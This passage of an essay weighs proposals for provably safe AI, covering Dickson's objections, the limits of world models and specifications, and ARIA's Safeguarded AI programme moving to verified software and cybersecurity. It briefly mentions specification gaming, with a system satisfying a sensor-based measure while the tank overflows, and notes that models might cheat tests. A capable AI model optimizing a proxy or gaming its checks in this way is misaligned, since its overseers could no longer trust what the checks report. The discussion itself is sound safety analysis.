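A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals also include narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The objection is fair, because such a machine only has to compare each order with a list of known pathogens, not simulate a human body. The list won't include new pathogens, however. A laboratory could instead let the machine make only sequences that experts have already approved. This would exclude new pathogens without any model of how they cause disease, but it would also exclude new medicines, which are a main reason for using AI in biology.

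Dickson also treats the proposals as promises that nothing will ever go wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro do write in those terms, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound on the probability of failure. That bound is still only as reliable as the world model behind it, and a proof about software can leave out many other risks. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with software that engineers had used a verification tool on. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

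A specification that measures the wrong thing can make matters worse. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. If the pump's specification limits the sensor's reading instead of the actual water level, a table that keeps the sensor dry will satisfy it even if the tank overflows.

These objections are weakest when the harm is inside the computer, because "nobody can log in without a valid password" is much easier to state precisely than "this sequence is harmless". ARIA has moved its programme in this direction, though for other reasons. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so paying a special team to build similar abilities seemed less worthwhile. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for that work to tools for modelling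 and proof. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. He also argued that a trusted proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

The original plan also had the political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that developers might not openly release high-risk models. Anyone with such a model can run it without a gatekeeper. The £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work, partly because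 he expects restricted systems to lose out to generally capable ones.
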